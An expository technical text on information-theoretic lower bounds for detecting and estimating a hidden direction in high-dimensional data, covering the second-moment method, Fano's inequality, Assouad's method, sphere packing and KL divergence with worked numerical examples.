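Ingster and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same scaling for inputs that need not be Gaussian. They showed that the error sum tends to 1 when nε²/√d and nε⁴ both tend to zero. The second condition is needed because their null model doesn't match the label variances. A signal of length ε raises the label variance from 1 to 1 + ε², so the variance alone is enough to detect the signal once n is much larger than 1/ε⁴, in any dimension.

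### A proof through the covariance of the pooled sample

Diakonikolas and colleagues, in the 2017 paper that describes the norm test, prove the lower bound for the Gaussian mean another way. They draw the hidden mean from a Gaussian centered at zero with variance 2ε²/d in each coordinate, so that its length is almost always above ε. They join the n samples into one long vector of nd numbers. Under the null, this vector is standard Gaussian. Under the planted model, it is still Gaussian with mean zero, because the hidden mean is too, but its entries are not all independent. The same coordinate in two different samples has covariance 2ε²/d, because both samples contain the same shift.

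The problem is now to distinguish two covariance matrices, Σ and the identity. Two centered Gaussians are hard to tell apart when the squared entries of Σ − I have a small sum. There are n²d nonzero entries of size 2ε²/d, so the sum is

n²d·(2ε²/d)² = 4n²ε⁴/d

which is small exactly when n is much smaller than √d/ε². (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the squares on n and ε², but the theorem needs them.)

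This proof makes the test's limits easier to see. Suppose the random mean has variance 1/d in each coordinate, so its typical length is 1, and take n = 50 and d = 10,000. Each coordinate of the scaled sum S/√n then has variance 1.005 under the planted model and 1 under the null. Estimating this variance from 10,000 coordinates gives a standard error of 0.014, almost three times the 0.005 difference between the models. The second-moment method needs a longer calculation but gives explicit error bounds. It also works when the planted data are not Gaussian, for example when the signal is confined to a few coordinates.

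### Why the direction must be random

If the planted model's direction w were fixed and known, both draws of the direction would be w, their overlap would be 1, and the second moment would be exp(nε²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for n = 50 and ε = 1. Comparing the null with this model cannot give a useful lower bound, because sixteen samples are enough when the direction is known.

Averaging the distributions before comparing them with the null matters because each individual distribution N(εw, I) is easy to distinguish from noise with 50 samples, but their average over all w is not.

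Randomness alone isn't enough to produce √d, either. Suppose the planted model chooses w at random from the d coordinate axes. Two draws coincide with probability 1/d and are otherwise perpendicular, so

C = 1 + (exp(nε²) − 1)/d

This becomes large once nε² passes log d, about 9 samples in the running example. Detection is much easier here because a statistician can check each coordinate separately, so on the order of (log d)/ε² samples suffice. The √d bound requires directions spread over the whole sphere, where checking candidates one at a time no longer works.

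### Rare pairs and the conditioning remedy

A large second moment doesn't show that detection is possible. Suppose the planted model is changed so that with probability 1/1,000 it uses the first coordinate axis instead of a random direction. Two independent draws both use that axis one time in a million, and when they do, their overlap is 1. With n = 50, these rare pairs raise C from at most 1.13 to about 5 × 10¹⁵. But the change alters the probability of any event by at most 0.001, so the two error probabilities of any test still add up to more than 0.81.

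In the original planted model, large overlaps don't cause this problem. A pair with overlap m contributes exp(nε²m), but its probability falls roughly like exp(−dm²/2). The product of the two is largest near m = nε²/d, which is 0.005 in the example with 50 samples. Pairs with much larger overlaps are too rare to contribute much.

When rare pairs dominate, we can choose an event that almost always occurs under the planted model and calculate the second moment conditional on it. In the modified example, the event is that the model did not use the special axis. If the event has probability 1 − δ, conditioning changes the total variation distance from the null by at most δ, so subtracting δ from a lower bound on the errors for the conditioned model gives a lower bound for the original one. *Testing for a Hidden Geometry in Random Graphs* (2026) credits this approach to a 1997 paper by Ingster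 and a 2013 paper by Butucea and Ingster.

The conditioning event can involve the noise as well as the signal. For a signal on a random coordinate axis, the second moment diverges once nε² exceeds log d, but in the limit of large d no test beats guessing until nε² approaches 2 log d. Between these two values, C is large because of datasets in which the coordinate of S/√n containing the signal is about twice its typical value. Such datasets are rare under the planted model but have very large likelihood ratios. Requiring every coordinate of S/√n to stay below √(2 log d) excludes them, and the conditional second moment then stays bounded for nε² almost up to 2 log d.

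*Optimal detection of planted stars via a random energy model* (2026) applies this kind of truncation to a random graph in which one hidden vertex may have extra links. The likelihood ratio there is also an average of exponentials, and the second moment without truncation works only for weaker signals. A factor of 2 in the sample size corresponds to a factor of √2 in the signal's length. Banks and colleagues studied a matrix with many hidden blocks and found the same factor of √2 between their plain lower bound and the signal level at which detection succeeds. They closed this gap by conditioning on the noise.

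*Sample Complexity of Correlation Detection in Erdős-Rényi graphs* (Huang and Yang, 2026) shows that a suitable event always exists when the total variation distance is small. One choice is to discard all data with a likelihood ratio above 2. Under the planted model, the discarded data have probability at most twice the total variation distance. For the remaining data, the ratio is within 1 of its mean, so its squared deviation is no larger than its absolute deviation. In practice, it is hard to find an event simple enough for the calculation.

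### Limits on detection are not limits on recovery

A signal can be impossible to detect and still possible to recover. Banks and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that the data are a random signal without any noise under the planted model, and a random draw from the same distribution under the null model. The data then have the same distribution under both models, so detection is impossible, but a statistician who knows that the data come from the planted model can read the signal directly.

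The Gaussian mean has no such exception, but a bounded second moment still doesn't give a sharp limit on recovery. The second moment stays bounded only up to about √d/ε² samples, and recovery remains impossible at far larger sample sizes.

For signals in additive Gaussian noise, Banks and colleagues prove that weak recovery fails if the KL divergence between the planted and null models is small compared with the total squared length of the signal. This divergence is at most log C, so a bound on log C can rule out weak recovery even when C itself is large. For the Gaussian mean, log C is at most n²ε⁴/(2d) and the n copies of the signal have total squared length nε², so weak recovery fails when n is much smaller than d/ε². The proof uses an identity, specific to Gaussian noise, that relates the squared error of the best estimate to how fast the mutual information grows with the strength of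 the signal.

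## Fano's inequality: turning estimation into a guessing game with many answers

Statisticians prove that recovery needs about d samples by replacing estimation with a guessing game. They fix a list of candidate directions, hide one in the data, and ask how often anyone could name the right one. Fano's inequality limits the success rate of every guesser, and it doesn't require Gaussian noise. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s for an MIT course on information transmission. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi and Wainwright, 2013) traces its use in estimation to Khasminskii and Ibragimov, whose first papers on the subject date from the late 1970s.

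### From estimating to guessing

We choose M unit vectors, each at least 2δ from all the others. We then pick one uniformly at random and generate the data from it. The guesser knows the list but not which vector we picked.

Suppose an estimator returns a vector ŵ that is less than δ away from the true candidate. By the triangle inequality, every other candidate is more than 2δ − δ = δ away from ŵ, so the candidate nearest to ŵ is the true one. An accurate estimator therefore also makes a good guesser, and

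P(‖ŵ − w‖ ≥ δ) ≥ smallest error probability of any guesser

For example, the d coordinate axes are √2 apart, so δ is about 0.71. An estimate within δ of the hidden axis has an overlap above 0.75 with it, so any method that reaches this overlap can also identify the axis.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the choice of list as something of an art. A longer list makes guessing harder, and so do similar candidates, because they produce similar data. But if the candidates are too close together, identifying the right one requires a very accurate estimate, so the bound rules out only estimates that accurate.

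### The inequality and its proof

Before seeing the data, the guesser faces M equally likely answers, an uncertainty (or entropy) of log M nats. The mutual information I between the hidden candidate and the data is the average amount by which the data reduce this uncertainty. Fano's inequality states that every guesser's error probability satisfies

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M

The proof measures the remaining uncertainty in two ways. After the data arrive, it is log M − I on average. The guess is computed from the data, so someone who sees only the guess is at least this uncertain. That person could resolve the uncertainty by first asking whether the guess is right, and a yes-or-no answer is worth at most log 2 nats. If the guess is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, M − 1 candidates remain, and finding the true one takes at most log(M − 1) nats. Therefore

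log M − I ≤ log 2 + error × log(M − 1)

Replacing log(M − 1) with the slightly larger log M and rearranging gives the inequality.

Suppose there are M = 1,024 candidates, so log M is 6.93 nats, and each sample carries at most 0.1 nats of information about which one is hidden.

| Samples | Information, at most | Error of any guesser, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 90% |
| 20 | 2 nats | 61% |
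| 40 | 4 nats | 32% |
| 60 | 6 nats | 3% |

No guesser can get the error down to one third with fewer than 40 samples.

The bound is not tight. With no data, a guesser is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, but the bound guarantees only 90 percent. This gap comes from the log 2 term, which matters less as the list grows. The gap is larger when each observation is a yes-or-no answer, a case that Scarlett and Cevher use as a toy example. Each answer carries at most log 2 nats, so after five answers the bound guarantees an error of at least 40 percent. But five answers have only 32 possible outcomes, so a guesser can name at most 32 of the 1,024 candidates and must be wrong at least about 97 percent of the time. Fano's bound typically falls gradually as the data accumulate, while the true error can stay near 1 until there is almost enough information. This changes the number of samples only by a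 constant factor, so the bound can still show how that number grows with d.

### How much the samples can reveal

To bound the mutual information, let P_v be the distribution of the data when candidate v is hidden, P̄ the average of these distributions over the list, and Q any reference distribution. Then

average over v of KL(P_v‖Q) = I + KL(P̄‖Q)

The identity follows from writing log(p_v/q) as log(p_v/p̄) + log(p̄/q) and averaging both sides. KL divergence is never negative, so I is at most the average divergence from the candidates to Q. We can choose whichever Q makes the calculation easiest, even one that isn't on the list.

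If we let Q be each candidate's distribution in turn and average the resulting bounds, we get the one Joshi and colleagues use, which is the average KL divergence between pairs of candidates. Scarlett and Cevher usually find a single reference slightly simpler. If no single reference is close to every candidate, they use several. If every candidate is within divergence κ of at least one of N references, I is at most log N + κ.

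Since KL divergence adds up over independent samples, taking the null model as Q for the Gaussian mean gives

I ≤ nε²/2

Each sample in the running example therefore provides at most half a nat of information about the direction. For perpendicular candidates, the pairwise version of this bound is about twice as large, which changes only the constant.

Comparing the null model with one fixed direction at a time gave no useful lower bound for detection. Such comparisons are enough for estimation, because the divergence only has to be small compared with log M, which can be very large.

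The identity also shows how the evidence divides between detection and recovery. Let w range over the whole sphere, so that P̄ is the planted model, and let Q be the null model. With 500 samples in the running example, the left side is 250 nats. The last term, KL(P̄‖Q), measures the evidence that a signal exists, and the second-moment bound limits it to log 268,000, or 12.5 nats. At least 237 of the 250 nats are therefore about the signal's direction, but this is far too little information to pin down a direction in 10,000 dimensions. The norm test still makes few errors at this sample size, even though the evidence for a signal is at most 12.5 nats.

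### Why two candidates are not enough

The simplest version of the guessing game has two candidates and is known as Le Cam's two-point method. As *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) states it, the bound is proportional to one minus the total variation distance, which is the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities. (The simplified form of Fano's inequality gives nothing for M = 2, because the log 2 term cancels log M.)

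No choice of two candidate directions can produce the factor d, because the guesser can project the data onto the line through them, as in detection with a known direction. If the candidates are 2δ apart, their projected means differ by 2δε, so about 1/(δε)² samples are enough to tell them apart in any dimension.

A longer list of candidates increases log M without raising the limit of ε²/2 nats per sample. With the 10,000 coordinate axes as candidates, however, log M is only 9.2, and Fano's inequality shows only that reducing the error probability to one third takes at least 11 samples. A bound proportional to d requires log M to be proportional to d, so the number of candidates must grow exponentially with the dimension. A high-dimensional sphere has room for that many well-separated directions.

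The lower bound for detection also compares just two distributions, but one of them, the planted model, is an average over all directions. Statisticians call this kind of comparison Le Cam's convex-hull method.

*Sharp Dimension-Dependent Rates for Gaussian Mixtures with an Unknown Common Covariance* (Bui, 2026) uses both the two-point method and Fano's inequality in one proof. In the simplest case, each sample comes from one of two equally likely Gaussians with means tw and −tw, and the statistician doesn't know the noise covariance. Bui reduces the noise along w just enough to make the overall covariance the same for every w. The direction w then affects only the fourth and higher moments, and the KL divergence per sample from a plain Gaussian is of order t⁸.

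For large d, Bui takes M directions, with M exponential in d, and chooses t so that the average divergence over all n samples is at most (log M)/8. The divergence then contributes at most 1/8 to Fano's bound on the chance of a correct guess. Since M is at least 16, the log 2 term adds at most 1/4, so every guesser is wrong at least 5/8 of the time. Setting nt⁸ proportional to d shows that the error in locating the means is at least of order (d/n)^(1/8). When the dimension stays below a fixed bound, Bui compares only two parameter settings and gets a lower bound of order n^(−1/8), which doesn't depend on d.

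A lower bound can miss the same factor when an algorithm chooses which data to collect. In a linear bandit problem, the algorithm repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward that depends linearly on it. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that finding an action within η of the best takes order d²/η² rounds. A general lower bound that extends the two-point method gives only d/η². Proofs of the full rate typically use Fano's or Assouad's method.

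Assouad's method breaks the problem into many two-candidate problems, one for each coordinate. Suppose every coordinate of w is either 1/√d or −1/√d, so recovering w means guessing d signs. Changing one sign moves the mean of each sample by only 2ε/√d, so determining that sign reliably takes order d/ε² samples, even if all the others are known. With 1,000 samples in the running example, every method gets at least 38 percent of the signs wrong on average. Each wrong sign adds at least 1/d to the squared distance between ŵ and w, so the average squared distance is at least 0.38. Assouad's method doesn't require finding a well-separated list, but it needs an error measure that adds up over coordinates.

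### Ruling out weak recovery

An average squared distance of at least 0.38 means an average overlap of at most 0.81. This rules out near-perfect estimates, but not an overlap of 0.5. Fano's inequality has a similar limitation when the guesser must name the exact candidate. At most 2d directions can all be √2 or more apart, so an exponentially long list needs closer spacing, and δ must be below 0.71. The argument can therefore rule out strong recovery but not weak recovery, because it cannot exclude overlaps of 0.75 or less.

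Duchi and Wainwright remove this limitation by counting a guess as correct if it falls within a distance r of the true candidate. In effect, the guesser names a short list, consisting of all the candidates that close to the guess. If no guess has more than N candidates within distance r, then

P(the guess misses by more than r) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log(M/N)

The proof is almost the same, except that the first question is now whether the truth is on the short list. If it is, finding it takes at most log N more nats, and if not, at most log M. In the example with 1,024 candidates, a guesser allowed a short list of up to 32 still misses at least 22 percent of the time after 20 samples, compared with at least 61 percent when naming a single candidate.

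The candidates no longer need to be far apart and can even fill a continuous region, in which case Duchi and Wainwright replace the ratio M/N with a ratio of volumes. For the Gaussian mean, they let the mean lie anywhere in a ball of radius 2r. A ball of radius r has only 2^(−d) of that volume, so locating the mean to within r takes about d log 2 nats, while n samples with unit noise provide at most 2nr². If r² is about 0.17d/n, the samples provide half the nats required, and in high dimensions every estimator misses by at least r about half the time. The squared error is therefore at least of order d/n, and the proof doesn't require constructing a list of candidates.

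For a hidden direction, the region is the sphere. Scarlett and Cevher describe another proof of Fano's inequality that covers this case too. Let q be the highest probability with which a blind guess, made without any data, can succeed. Then for any method that uses the data,

P(success) ≤ (I + log 2)/log(1/q)

For naming the exact candidate, q is 1/M, and for naming a short list of N candidates, it is N/M. For reaching an overlap of at least ρ with a random direction, q is at most exp(−dρ²/2), so success requires about dρ²/2 nats. In the running example, an overlap of 0.5 requires at least 1,250 nats. With 500 samples, which contain 250 nats, the probability of reaching that overlap is at most 20 percent, and with 100 samples it is at most 4 percent. For any fixed ρ, this upper bound tends to zero when n is much smaller than d/ε², so weak recovery is impossible.

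We can get a sharper result by bounding the average overlap instead of the probability of success. A standard lower bound on KL divergence, due to Donsker and Varadhan, gives for every positive λ

I ≥ λ × (average overlap) − log(average of exp(λ⟨u, v⟩))

where u and v are independent random directions. The second-moment calculation for detection contained the same average, with λ = nε², and showed that it is at most exp(λ²/(2d)). Setting λ to d times the average overlap gives

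I ≥ d × (average overlap)²/2

Since I is at most nε²/2, no estimator can have an average overlap above ε√(n/d). With 500 samples in the running example, this limit is 0.224, and the sample mean reaches 0.218. Reaching an average overlap of 0.5 takes at least 2,500 samples when d = 10,000, and at least 25 million when d = 100 million.

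## How many distinguishable directions a sphere holds

We can compare areas to prove that a high-dimensional sphere has room for the exponentially long list of candidate directions that Fano's inequality requires, without constructing any of them.

### Packing and covering numbers

Distances here are straight-line distances, so unit vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. For a region T of the sphere, the packing number M(s) is the largest number of points in T that all lie at least s from one another. The covering number N(s) is the smallest number of points in T such that every point of T is less than s from one of them. The two are close relatives:

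M(2s) ≤ N(s) ≤ M(s)

The second inequality holds because a largest packing with spacing s is also a covering. If some point of T were at least s from every member, we could add it and get a larger packing. The first inequality holds because two points at least 2s apart cannot both be less than s from the same center, so a covering needs a separate center for each point of a packing with spacing 2s.

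### Comparing the areas of two caps

A cap of radius r is the part of the sphere less than r from a given center. Take a cap of radius r and place in it a largest packing with a smaller spacing s. Caps of radius s around the M packed points cover the large cap, so their total area is at least as large. (Some overlap or stick out past the edge, but this only adds to the total.) All the small caps have the same area, so

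M ≥ (area of a cap of radius r) / (area of a cap of radius s)

Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018), in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, credit this covering argument to Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner. They write the area of a cap that extends to an angle θ from its center as a constant times

∫₀^θ sin^(d−2) x dx

Each value of x contributes a thin ring of radius sin x. Substituting sin x = t·sin θ turns the integral into

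sin^(d−1) θ × ∫₀¹ t^(d−2)/√(1 − t² sin² θ) dt

The remaining integral increases with θ up to 90 degrees. It is therefore larger for the larger cap, and leaving it out can only lower the ratio of areas. For caps no larger than a hemisphere, this gives

M ≥ (sin θ_r / sin θ_s)^(d−1)

where θ_r and θ_s are the angles of the two caps, and sin θ_r = r√(1 − r²/4).

In the running example, suppose the cap has radius 1/2 and the points are at least 1/4 apart. The two sines are 0.4841 and 0.2480, and their ratio is 1.952. The cap therefore holds at least 1.952^9,999 points, a number with about 2,900 digits. Fano's inequality uses the logarithm of this number, which is about 6,690 nats.

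Even a small cap can hold a number of distinguishable directions that grows exponentially with d. With radius 4δ and spacing 2δ, the ratio of the sines approaches 2 as δ shrinks, so log M is about 0.69(d − 1). *Tackling small eigen-gaps*, a 2020 paper on estimating eigenvectors of a noisy matrix, relies on the same fact. It places unit vectors around the true eigenvector, with a radius and a spacing that both shrink as the signal gets stronger. The logarithm of the number of vectors is the dimension times a constant that depends only on the ratio of radius to spacing.

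### A list for the whole sphere and a list for a small cap

The whole sphere holds more points than a cap. It consists of two hemispheres, and a hemisphere is a cap whose angle has sine 1, so

M ≥ 2/(sin θ_s)^(d−1)

With spacing 1/4 in the running example, log M is at least 13,900 nats, about twice its value in the cap of radius r = 1/2. But candidates spread over the whole sphere also produce more varied data, so each sample can carry up to ε²/2 = 0.5 nats about which one is hidden. In the cap, every candidate is within r of the center c, and using N(εc, I) as the reference distribution shows that each sample carries at most ε²r²/2 = 0.125 nats.

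The table shows the lower bound from each list on the number of samples needed to estimate w to within δ at least half the time, with d = 10,000 and ε = 1.

| Accuracy δ | List over the whole sphere | List in a cap of radius 4δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 13,900 | 26,700 |
| 1/100 | 39,100 | 4.3 million |
| 1/1,000 | 62,100 | 433 million |

For a fixed accuracy, either list shows that recovery takes order d samples. As δ shrinks, the list over the whole sphere gives a bound that grows only like d·log(1/δ)/ε², because only the list's length changes. The list in the cap keeps about the same length, but its candidates become harder to tell apart, so its bound grows like d/(ε²δ²).

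A cap radius of twice the spacing is close to the best choice. A wider cap holds more directions, but log M grows only with the logarithm of the radius, while the information per sample grows with the square of the radius. For small δ, the best ratio of radius to spacing is √e, about 1.65, which improves the bound by only 6 percent.

For richer families of signals, a packing of the whole space can be enough to give the right rate. Chen and Xi (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds*, estimate an unknown function with slope at most 1 on an interval. The logarithm of the packing number for such functions grows like 1/δ, which is fast enough. On the sphere it grows only like log(1/δ).

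We can also build a local packing from a global one. Agterberg (2026), in *Statistically and Computationally Optimal Estimation and Inference of Common Subspaces*, does this for subspaces, and for a single direction the recipe is simple. Start with widely spaced unit vectors vᵢ in d − 1 dimensions, choose a small number a, and form

(√(1 − a), √a·vᵢ)

These are unit vectors in d dimensions, all equally far from the first axis, and the distances between them are √a times the original distances. For the cap of radius 1/2 with spacing 1/4, this puts all the points on the rim and gives about 6,950 nats, slightly more than comparing the areas directly gives.

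*SqueezeFit* (2018) handles regions of any shape by rotating a largest packing of the whole sphere. If the packing has M points, a random rotation puts an average of M times the region's share of the sphere's area in the region. At least one rotation must therefore put at least that many points there.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Both lists above rule out only accurate estimates. A list whose directions are nearly perpendicular to one another can also rule out weak recovery, with any fixed overlap t.

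The limit of 2d directions, or 20,000 in the running example, applies only if they are all at least 90 degrees apart. Relaxing this requirement slightly makes room for far more. If the overlap between any two directions may be as large as ρ, the angle between them has a sine of at least √(1 − ρ²) when it is acute, and the sphere holds at least

2(1 − ρ²)^(−(d−1)/2)

of them. With ρ = 0.2, an angle of 78.5 degrees, that is more than 10^88 directions.

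The directions don't need to be carefully arranged. Two random directions have an overlap above 0.2 with probability at most exp(−dρ²/2) = e^(−200). If we draw e^99 directions at random, they form fewer than e^198 pairs, so most likely no pair has an overlap above 0.2. This simple method gives about half the exponent.

An estimate ŵ can have a sizable overlap with only a few of these directions at once. Suppose N of them each have overlap at least t with ŵ. Their sum then has an inner product of at least Nt with ŵ, so the sum has length at least Nt. But its squared length is at most N + N(N − 1)ρ, because the directions have length 1 and pairwise overlaps of at most ρ. Comparing the two gives

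N ≤ (1 − ρ)/(t² − ρ)

as long as ρ is below t². For t = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, N is at most 16. An estimate with overlap 0.5 therefore narrows more than 10^88 candidates down to a list of 16. By the version of Fano's inequality for short lists, this takes at least about 200 samples if it is to succeed half the time.

This bound is numerically weak, since the argument based on the average overlap gave 2,500 samples for the same target, but it grows in proportion to d. For any fixed t, setting ρ = t²/2 keeps the short list below 2/t² candidates in every dimension, while log M is at least about dt⁴/8.

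A similar rule holds for hidden matrices. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) considers a square matrix of rank r hidden in noise, and uses an inequality similar to Fano's to prove that weak recovery requires mutual information of at least order r times the number of rows.

### Mistakes that change the count

Fano's argument uses points 2δ apart, and the caps that must cover the region also have radius 2δ. It is easy to use half that radius by mistake. Caps of radius δ don't overlap, but they can leave gaps, so they give an upper limit on the number of points instead of a lower one. In the example with spacing 1/4, dividing by the area of a cap of radius 1/8 would give about 13,600 nats, twice what the argument proves. The outer cap needs its own constant, since two points in a cap of radius 4δ can be almost 8δ apart. Joshi and colleagues write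 C for several different constants in this step. This doesn't affect the order of the result, but calculating actual numbers requires separating the constants.

Another mistake is to use the volume of a d-dimensional ball, which grows like r^d, although the sphere's surface has only d − 1 dimensions. On a circle (d = 2), halving the spacing doubles the number of points, but the volume formula predicts four times as many. In high dimensions, this extra factor of 2 hardly matters. Ignoring the sphere's curvature matters more because it replaces 1.952 with 2 in the running example and overstates log M by about 240 nats.

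Finally, w and −w may produce the same data, for example when the label depends only on the square of ⟨w, x⟩. If a list contains both, the guesser cannot tell them apart with any amount of data, and the error bounded by Fano's inequality would include failures unrelated to sample size. We can avoid this by using the smaller of ‖u − v‖ and ‖u + v‖ as the distance. Each point in a packing of the whole sphere then rules out two caps instead of one. This at most halves our lower bound on M, so the bound on log M falls by at most 0.69 nats out of 13,900. The bound for a cap of radius 1/2 stays the same because no two points in the cap are close to opposite.

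*One-Bit Phase Retrieval* (2024) studies a problem with this sign ambiguity. In that problem, the signal's length can also vary between two limits, so the candidates fill a thick shell instead of a sphere, and comparing ordinary volumes is correct.

### Exact packing numbers are not needed

Mathematicians don't know the exact packing numbers in most dimensions. The best-known case is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. The points of contact are at least 60 degrees apart, so the kissing number is the packing number of the sphere for spacing 1. Jenssen and colleagues list it as known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

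For large d, the covering argument shows that the kissing number is at least about (2/√3)^d. The best upper bound cited by Jenssen and colleagues, proved by Kabatyanskii and Levenshtein, is about 2^(0.4041d). For d = 10,000, the logarithms of these bounds are about 1,440 and 2,800 nats. The bounds differ by a factor of about e^1,360, but their logarithms differ only by a factor of about two, and the sample size depends on the logarithm. Jenssen and colleagues improved the lower bound by a factor proportional to d, which is an advance in geometry but adds only about 6 nats to the logarithm at this d.

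A cruder list, using only directions whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, is enough to show that recovery takes order d samples. The covering argument, which coding theorists call the Gilbert–Varshamov bound when it is applied to sign patterns, gives at least 2^(d/8) patterns that differ from one another in at least d/8 places. The corresponding directions are at least 0.71 apart, and log M is at least 866 nats in the running example.

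Volume comparisons can lose more than a constant factor under other measures of error. The lecture notes *Fano's method* estimate a Gaussian mean and measure the error by its largest coordinate. The volume argument then gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on d, but the correct bound grows like √(log d). A list with one candidate along each coordinate axis recovers the missing factor. The geometry also changes if the signal is sparse. Scarlett and Cevher describe a packing of vectors with k nonzero coordinates for which log M is only of order k·log(d/k).

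### Hidden subspaces

Sometimes the hidden object is an r-dimensional subspace, such as the plane spanned by two directions. The set of all such subspaces, called the Grassmannian, then takes the place of the sphere. Specifying a subspace takes r(d − r) numbers, and its packing number grows accordingly. For a spacing of √r·η, where η is small, Agterberg uses the bounds

(c/η)^(r(d−r)) ≤ M ≤ (C/η)^(r(d−r))

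with constants c and C that don't depend on the dimensions. For r = 1 the exponent is d − 1, as on the sphere, and a one-dimensional subspace contains both w and −w, so the sign problem disappears. Five hidden dimensions in a space of 10,000 give an exponent of 49,975.

*Private Matrix Approximation and Geometry of Unitary Orbits* (2022) extends the lower bound to unitary orbits. A unitary orbit is the set of all matrices we can get from a given diagonal matrix by applying complex rotations to its eigenvectors. The paper bounds the packing number of the whole orbit (a global list) and of the part inside a ball (a local list).

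Agterberg applies the subspace bound to L noisy d × d matrices that share a hidden subspace. Each matrix has signal strength λ and noise level σ. For fixed r, a local packing argument with Fano's inequality shows that estimation is impossible when L is much smaller than dσ²/λ². This has the same form as the d/ε² samples needed for a single direction, with L in place of the number of samples and λ/σ in place of ε.

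## From KL divergence to the full lower bound, and estimators that match it

Fano's inequality compares the number of candidate directions with the information in the samples. The number of candidates depends only on the geometry of the sphere, so the model affects the bound only through the information, which depends on the KL divergence between the data distributions that two nearby directions produce.

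### The divergence between two directions

For the Gaussian mean, the log-likelihood ratio between directions u and v for one sample x is ε⟨u − v, x⟩, because εu and εv have the same length and the other terms cancel. If u is the true direction, x averages εu, so

KL(P_u‖P_v) = ε²(1 − ⟨u, v⟩) = ‖εu − εv‖²/2

With ε = 1, the KL divergence between the distributions for two directions half a unit apart is 0.125 nats per sample. Each sample therefore multiplies the odds of the true direction against the other by a geometric average of e^0.125, or about 1.13.

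In regression, the inputs have the same distribution for every w, so all the evidence is in the labels. Suppose that y = f(⟨w, x⟩) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². For a given input, the two candidate directions predict normal labels with the same variance and different means. Averaging over inputs gives the formula that Joshi and colleagues state for this model:

KL(P_u‖P_v) = average over x of (f(⟨u, x⟩) − f(⟨v, x⟩))² / (2σ²)

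If the regression function is linear with coefficient vector εw, this equals ε²‖u − v‖²/(2σ²). When the signal explains half of the label's variance, ε² = σ² = 0.5, and the divergence is the same as for a Gaussian mean with ε = 1. The two problems therefore have the same lower bound for recovery, but the regression test needs twice as many samples for detection. This is because the test depends on the share of variance explained, which cannot exceed 1, and the divergence depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which has no upper limit.

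To cover other link functions and other kinds of noise, Joshi and colleagues assume that the divergence grows at most quadratically. They write each input as a length r times a unit vector z and consider two possible values, s and t, of the hidden projection ⟨w, z⟩. The corresponding label distributions must satisfy

KL(labels given r and t ‖ labels given r and s) ≤ d·L·K(r)·(t − s)²

where L is a constant and K(r) has a finite average, which we can take to be 1. The factor d compensates for the length of z. Since z is a random unit vector, the square of its projection on u − v averages ‖u − v‖²/d. Averaging over the inputs therefore cancels the d and leaves

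KL(P_u‖P_v) ≤ L‖u − v‖²

Linear regression with Gaussian inputs satisfies the condition with L = ε²/(2σ²) and K(r) = r²/d. The Gaussian mean problem has no labels, but its divergence has the same form, with L = ε²/2.

### The order-d bound and its constants

Under this condition, Joshi and colleagues prove that for every estimator ŵ there is a direction w for which the average squared distance between them is at least a constant times d/(nL). Reaching any fixed accuracy therefore takes on the order of d samples.

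A cap of radius 4δ contains a list of candidate directions at least 2δ apart, and for small δ the logarithm of the list's length is about 0.69(d − 1). Every candidate is within 4δ of the cap's center, so n samples carry at most 16nLδ² nats about which candidate is the true one. By Fano's inequality, any guess of the true candidate is wrong at least about half the time if the samples carry at most half the nats needed to identify it. Setting 16nLδ² equal to half of 0.69(d − 1) and solving for δ² gives a squared error of order d/(nL).

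For the running example, take δ = 1/8. The list in the cap of radius 1/2, with candidates at least 1/4 apart, has a log M of about 6,690 nats, and each sample carries at most 0.125 nats. The probability of error therefore stays at or above one half as long as

0.125n + 0.69 ≤ 6,690/2

which holds up to n ≈ 26,700. With fewer samples than that, every estimator has, for some w, at least an even chance of missing by 1/8 or more. This level of accuracy therefore costs at least 53 times the 500 samples that the norm test needs for detection.

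As with tests, a random rotation turns the worst direction into a typical one, so every estimator also misses at least half the time when w is random.

The constant in the published theorem needs some care. Let a be the ratio of the cap's radius to the spacing, which is 2 in the example. Joshi and colleagues state the lower bound as

(d − 1)·log a / (8nLa²)

but the last line of their proof has 1/(8La) where the theorem has log a/(8La²). The theorem has the right form, since the divergence grows with the square of the cap's radius. However, the spacing is twice the accuracy, and keeping track of that factor changes the 8 to 16, so the list argument proves only half the stated value.

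The stated value is still correct for large d and n much larger than d. We can prove this by letting w lie anywhere in the cap, instead of restricting it to a list, and using Duchi and Wainwright's continuous version of Fano's inequality. Candidates no longer have to be 2δ apart for an error of δ to count, so a cap of radius 2δ is enough, and each sample carries only a quarter as much information about a direction in it. The squared error is then at least twice the stated value. In the running example, the same calculation raises the number of samples from 26,700 to about 110,000.

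Duchi and Wainwright gain another factor of two by adding up the bounds for all radii instead of choosing one. For an unrestricted Gaussian mean with unit noise, they show that the worst-case average squared error is at least about 0.17d/n in high dimensions. The list argument gives about 0.02d/n, and the exact value is d/n. For linear regression with fixed inputs, n ≥ d and d ≥ 9, their lower bound on the squared error of the coefficients is σ²d/(12n) divided by the square of the largest singular value of X/√n. That singular value is close to 1 for standard Gaussian inputs when n is much larger than d.

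We can also easily lose a factor in the other direction. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison place at least 2^d candidate means in a ball whose radius is twice the spacing, and bound the divergence between any two of them using the ball's diameter. This method is simple and gives the right order. But the diameter is twice the radius, so the bound on the information is four times the one we get by measuring from the center. In the running example, this would reduce the lower bound on the sample size from 26,700 to about 6,700.

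### Steeper and flatter divergences

The KL divergence does not always grow quadratically, though it typically does in smooth models. Suppose the label is the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, flipped with probability 0.1. Two directions u and v predict different labels only when x falls between their dividing planes, which happens with probability equal to the angle between u and v divided by π. Each such input contributes 0.8·log 9, or 1.76 nats, to the divergence. The divergence is therefore proportional to the distance between u and v, not its square, and the smoothness condition fails.

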